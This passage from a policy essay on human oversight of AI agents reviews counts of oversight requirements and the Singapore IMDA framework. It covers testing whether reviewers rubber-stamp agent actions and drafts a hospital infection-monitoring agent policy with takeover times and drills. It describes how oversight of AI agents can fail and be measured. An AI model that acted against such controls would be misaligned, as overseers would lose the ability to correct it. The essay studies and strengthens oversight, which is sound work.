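| Starting again after a stop | 4 | 3 |
| Telling the user that a decision aid is out of its depth | 3 | 0 |

Requirements about responsibility make up 3.6% of the first collection, failure recovery 3.0%, and warnings about a decision aid's limits 0.8%. These types are rare in both collections, so Mavridou and colleagues conclude that there is a real gap in how specifications treat failure, restart and handover.

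Having few requirements on a subject does not prove that it is neglected, because one good rule may be enough, and may matter more than a hundred minor ones. In aviation, for example, a few sentences establish whether the controller or the collision-avoidance system prevails when they conflict.

How neglected failure recovery looks also depends on how the requirement types are defined. It accounts for only 11 of the 361 requirements, but protective actions, safe states, override and restart also concern what happens when normal operation ends. Together the five types account for 54 requirements, or 15%, which looks much less like neglect. In the second collection, they account for only 23 of 448, or 5%.

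That difference shows how much the counts depend on the sources. If failure recovery had been as common in the second collection as in the first, about 14 requirements would have covered it instead of one. The second collection includes nine papers from a research conference on human-robot interaction, and a researcher studying how a robot should greet people has little reason to specify a restart procedure. Mavridou and colleagues acknowledge that aerospace dominates their first collection and that they used English-language sources and Western standards. They also left out wider searches on human-machine teams to keep the focus on robots, so the counts are weak evidence about office software.

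Even a requirement in the right row can leave the question open. NASA requires a robot to protect itself or ask the operator to take control if its "operational safety threshold is exceeded". This specifies who acts, but the designer has to supply the threshold. In the responsibility row, the Federal Aviation Administration requires a system to show whether the person or the machine is expected to perform an operation at a given time. That prevents each from waiting for the other, but it does not establish who is accountable for the result. Another of the agency's requirements is more useful than most because it deals with time. Under it, early warnings of a failure should take account of how long the user needs to adjust to the extra work.

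The counts are better evidence of what authors tend to write about than of how safe the resulting systems are. Measuring safety would require comparing accidents or failed handovers in systems built with and without such requirements. A project team can still use the types as a checklist. In the second collection, the 76 healthcare requirements included four on responsibility and one on override, but none on protective actions, safe states or recovery from failure. These requirements come from only three sources, so they do not describe healthcare as a whole, but a hospital that copied its specification from those sources would need to add requirements on the missing topics.

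The five specialists Mavridou and colleagues interviewed questioned the assumption that control runs only from person to robot. Some described situations in which the robot has to guide or briefly overrule the person, especially under time pressure. A specification that contains only a human override has no rule for those cases.

### Broad texts and local conditions

The simplest explanation for the gaps is that the guidelines cover too many kinds of system. The AI Act applies to systems that rank job applicants and to safety components of lifts, and no single takeover time could suit both. Narrower rules tend to be more precise. UN Regulation 157 covers one kind of automated driving, so it can specify how many seconds a driver has to take over.

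Guidelines give no maximum takeover time because they cover many kinds of system, but that doesn't explain why they don't require someone to choose one for each system. A requirement such as "State the longest time a person may need to take over, and show that the system stays safe for that long" applies equally well to a lift and a lorry. For a system that ranks job applicants, the time might be two days, and stating it would take little effort.

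Differences in local conditions are a stronger reason for guidelines to leave answers open. Safe thresholds depend on each organisation's cases and staff, so a single threshold set by the EU or NIST would be too strict for some organisations and too lax for others.

But a company can work out its own answers, as Dayos, a business software automation company, did in an example from Singapore's framework. Dayos built an agent to handle its internal IT support requests. According to IMDA, the company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a repair, which an engineer has to approve. The agent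 does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

This answers the first two questions clearly and part of the third. The published account does not cover what happens if the agent goes down and people suddenly have to handle the 60%, or how quickly an engineer has to respond. It also comes from the company itself and includes no error rates. Even so, a company that can sort its requests into three tiers can presumably write down who takes over each tier. Organisations should be free to choose answers that suit their local conditions, but they should still answer every question.

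### Should each industry write its own details?

Defenders of general guidelines reply that the detail belongs in sector standards. Aviation regulators know how much time a pilot needs, and they can update a technical standard more easily than a parliament can amend a law. The AI Act takes this approach, relying on technical standards to turn its general duties into testable ones.

The best sector rules support the reply, and EASA is now trying to produce more of them for European aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that NPA 2025-07 sets out a generic framework, which a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers, drones, aerodromes and ground handling, along with all the related technical specifications. A pilot and a baggage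 handler need different takeover rules, so the generic framework is only the second step in a process that began with the AI Act.

Relying on this chain has three problems. First, companies may deploy systems before the last step is finished. Second, some uses have no sector regulator to finish it. Purchasing spare parts, for example, isn't regulated the way aviation is, and a general-purpose agent may both order parts and screen job applicants. Third, many of the requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected came from sector standards, and these also often left out thresholds or included little about recovery.

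It would be reasonable for general law to require an answer to each question, for sector standards to set the answers that should be the same everywhere, and for each organisation to supply the rest before using the system. All airlines need the same rule for responding to a collision warning, because the aircraft involved may belong to different airlines. Hospitals can safely have different rules about who takes over from an agent at night, as long as staff who work in more than one know which rule applies.

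### How would an inspector know that oversight works?

Guidelines may also stay vague because it is hard to measure whether oversight works. An inspector can easily check that a company has appointed an overseer, trained her and given her a stop button, but it is much harder to check whether she would notice a dangerous order.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between testing oversight with checklists and running experiments with real overseers. Checklists take little effort but may miss ineffective oversight, while experiments give an inspector more information but take time and have to fit the setting. It is also unclear when a company should repeat such an experiment, since its result may no longer hold after a model update or a change of staff.

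IMDA suggests two measures that any company can collect: how often people reject or change the agent's actions, and how long they take to respond. A very low rejection rate or very quick responses may mean that reviewers approve everything. The framework also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

Rejection rates, review times and disagreement between reviewers are useful as warnings but can't show that oversight works. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. One reviewer rejects exactly those 20, while another rejects 20 at random and catches an average of 0.4 harmful ones (20 × 20/1,000). Both have a rejection rate of 2%, and both may spend half a minute on each request. Similarly, a reviewer whose decisions differ from her colleagues' may be the careless one or the only careful one.

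To tell them apart, the company has to know which requests were harmful. It can plant some harmful ones in a safe environment, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many the reviewers catch. If a reviewer catches 59 out of 59, the company can be 95% confident that she would miss fewer than one in twenty of the same kind. If she misses one, the company needs 93 tests to reach the same conclusion. Testing each reviewer this way is a lot of work, but a company that only needs to know how a team performs could test the team together. The result applies only to harms like those the company planted.

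The lack of a perfect measure is an obstacle, but it doesn't justify having no measure. Regulators in other fields already accept tests of limited scope. For example, inspectors want to know how long a fire drill took, even though a drill on a Tuesday morning doesn't prove that everyone would escape on a Saturday night.

### Who gains from a person nominally in charge?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, is more critical of oversight rules. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he studied 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, others stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others demanded "meaningful" human involvement. His argument runs as follows:

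1. These policies rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Research suggests that people are generally unable to do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore provide little of the protection they promise.
4. The promise still makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, and for agencies and suppliers to avoid blame for the harm.

Green concludes that oversight by an individual should not be what makes an algorithm acceptable. An agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency goes ahead.

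Later experiments, including those with nurses and with people approving a coding agent's commands, support the second premise, but it does not hold for every arrangement. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists and AI together found more cancers than two radiologists did, under a rule that the researchers had tested. This does not refute Green, since the hospitals had the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce, but it suggests that the quality of the arrangement matters more than whether it includes a person.

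Guidelines may also be vague because, according to his fourth premise, vagueness benefits some of the people involved. A supplier that describes its product as decision support can say that the user made the decision. A manager can keep the savings from automation and still have an employee to blame. If a guideline required the supplier to state how many seconds the user needs to act, the supplier and the manager would find it harder to hold the user responsible for acting too late.

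The law can strengthen this incentive. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender has a reason to have a clerk approve each refusal, even if the clerk changes nothing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the restriction this way by ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. That shifts attention from whether a person is involved to what the person contributes.

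It is hard to say how much such incentives shaped the guidelines themselves. A company can benefit from a vague clause without having asked for it, and the people who drafted the clause may not have known what to write. Singapore's framework also advises auditing whether reviewers are rubber-stamping, which is hard to explain if the framework was meant to keep people only nominally in charge. Incentives probably better explain why organisations don't answer the questions that guidelines leave to them. Answering them costs money and creates a document that a court could use against the organisation, while a general promise of oversight costs almost nothing. Britain's rules for self-driving vehicles show that a legislature can change these incentives by making the company responsible in advance.

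The public review that Green proposes makes sense for a government algorithm that affects people's benefits or freedom, but it would be excessive for every change to a hospital's list of blood tests. For smaller decisions, it may be enough to publish the eight answers and have someone outside the project check the evidence for them.

### One vague clause, rewritten for a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to watch the records of adults on four general wards for signs of serious infection. The agent may order blood tests but can only propose antibiotics. The hospital's first draft policy reads: "The system shall operate under appropriate human oversight, and clinicians shall remain responsible for all decisions."

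A nurse could not tell from this whether to take blood for a test that no doctor has requested. A doctor could not tell whether she is responsible for a test result that she didn't know was coming. The following version answers all eight questions, with numbers invented for the example:

| Question | The hospital's rule |
|---|---|
| Who decides what | The agent may order any of five named blood tests, at most twice per patient in 24 hours. It may propose an antibiotic, but only a doctor can prescribe one. The prescribing system rejects prescriptions from the agent's account. |
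| When the AI's judgement stands | A test order stands if the patient's vital signs are less than an hour old, the patient has not refused blood tests, and at least 90% of audited orders at that confidence level were justified. Otherwise the agent asks the ward doctor. An antibiotic proposal never takes effect without a doctor. |
| Who prevails | The patient's refusal comes first, then the doctor's decision. A nurse can put a test on hold until the doctor decides. The agent can't reorder a cancelled test for 12 hours without the doctor's agreement. |
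| Who is accountable | The deputy medical director answers for the list of tests and the limits. The ward doctor answers for acting on results and for each antibiotic decision. The supplier must announce model changes 30 days ahead. |
| What triggers the fallback | A separate program detects that data from a ward have stopped for five minutes or that test orders have reached twice their usual number. Any member of staff can also suspend the agent. |
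| Who takes over, how fast, into what state | The nurse in charge and the on-call doctor receive the alert together, and one of them must accept within five minutes. The agent orders nothing new, and staff check patients by hand, starting with those it flagged most recently. If nobody accepts, the emergency team comes to the ward. |
| How the fallback is proved | The hospital holds 20 unannounced drills before the agent starts and four a year afterwards, including nights and weekends. Doctors also review simulated cases with planted errors. |
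| How the rules are revised | A committee reviews them every six months and after any model update, serious incident or change in antibiotic guidelines. The agent's permission to order tests expires unless the committee renews it. |

The split between tests and antibiotics depends on how much harm a mistake can do and whether anyone can undo it. A needless blood test causes some discomfort, and a nurse can cancel it before taking the blood. An antibiotic can cause a severe allergic reaction, and nobody can take back a dose once the patient has received it. But withholding an antibiotic can also kill, so a doctor who suspects a dangerous infection must be free to prescribe before the agent's tests come back. The hospital should put this in the staff instructions, because doctors could otherwise see a pending test as a reason to wait.

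Ordering tests also creates work for other people. If the agent orders 60 tests overnight and nobody reads the results, the hospital has drawn a lot of blood without benefit and may have missed a warning. Each order must therefore name the doctor who will receive the result, and she must know she has been named. If her shift ends before the result arrives, the order must name her successor instead. She can fairly be held responsible for acting on a result only if she receives it, so the software should alert a second doctor if she hasn't opened an urgent result within, say, 30 minutes.

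The five-minute limits are calculated backwards from a treatment deadline. Suppose the hospital aims to give antibiotics within an hour of a patient showing signs of septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data link fails just as a patient starts to deteriorate. Detecting the failure takes 5 minutes, accepting the alert 5, finding and examining the patient 15, and prescribing, preparing and giving the drug 30. The total is 55 minutes, which leaves 5 to spare.

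An earlier version of the rule might have alerted the nurse first, and the doctor only if the nurse did not accept within five minutes. That second wait would have used up the whole margin. Alerting both at once avoids the wait, but each may assume the other has accepted, so both screens have to show who did. The one-hour limit on vital signs can't serve as the trigger either. If the hospital noticed the broken link only when a patient's data were an hour old, the hour would be over before anyone started to look for the patient.

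The drills should include a failure on all four wards at the same time. Each ward has its own nurse in charge, but they may share one on-call doctor, who can't examine patients in four places within 15 minutes. If the drill confirms this, the hospital needs a second doctor on call or a rule that experienced nurses examine patients first. Even 20 successful drills in a row would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, so the hospital should keep recording the results of later drills.

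The hospital could test how doctors review the antibiotic proposals by giving them simulated cases, some with a planted error such as penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. It should not plant errors in real patients' records. It could also ask doctors to note which infection they suspect before they see the agent's proposal, at least in non-urgent cases. If doctors accept nearly every proposal but often miss the planted errors, the proposals are in practice prescriptions, and the committee should treat them that way when it decides whether to let them continue.

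After a year, the hospital might want the agent to start a first dose of a standard antibiotic when no doctor can reach the ward in time. The agent's record in ordering tests would not justify this. The committee would need evidence about allergies, wrong diagnoses and delays. It would also need someone to monitor the patient after the dose, and a rule for when a nurse thinks the drug is wrong. The nurse should be able to stop the dose at once, because she is at the bedside and may know something that is not in the patient's chart.
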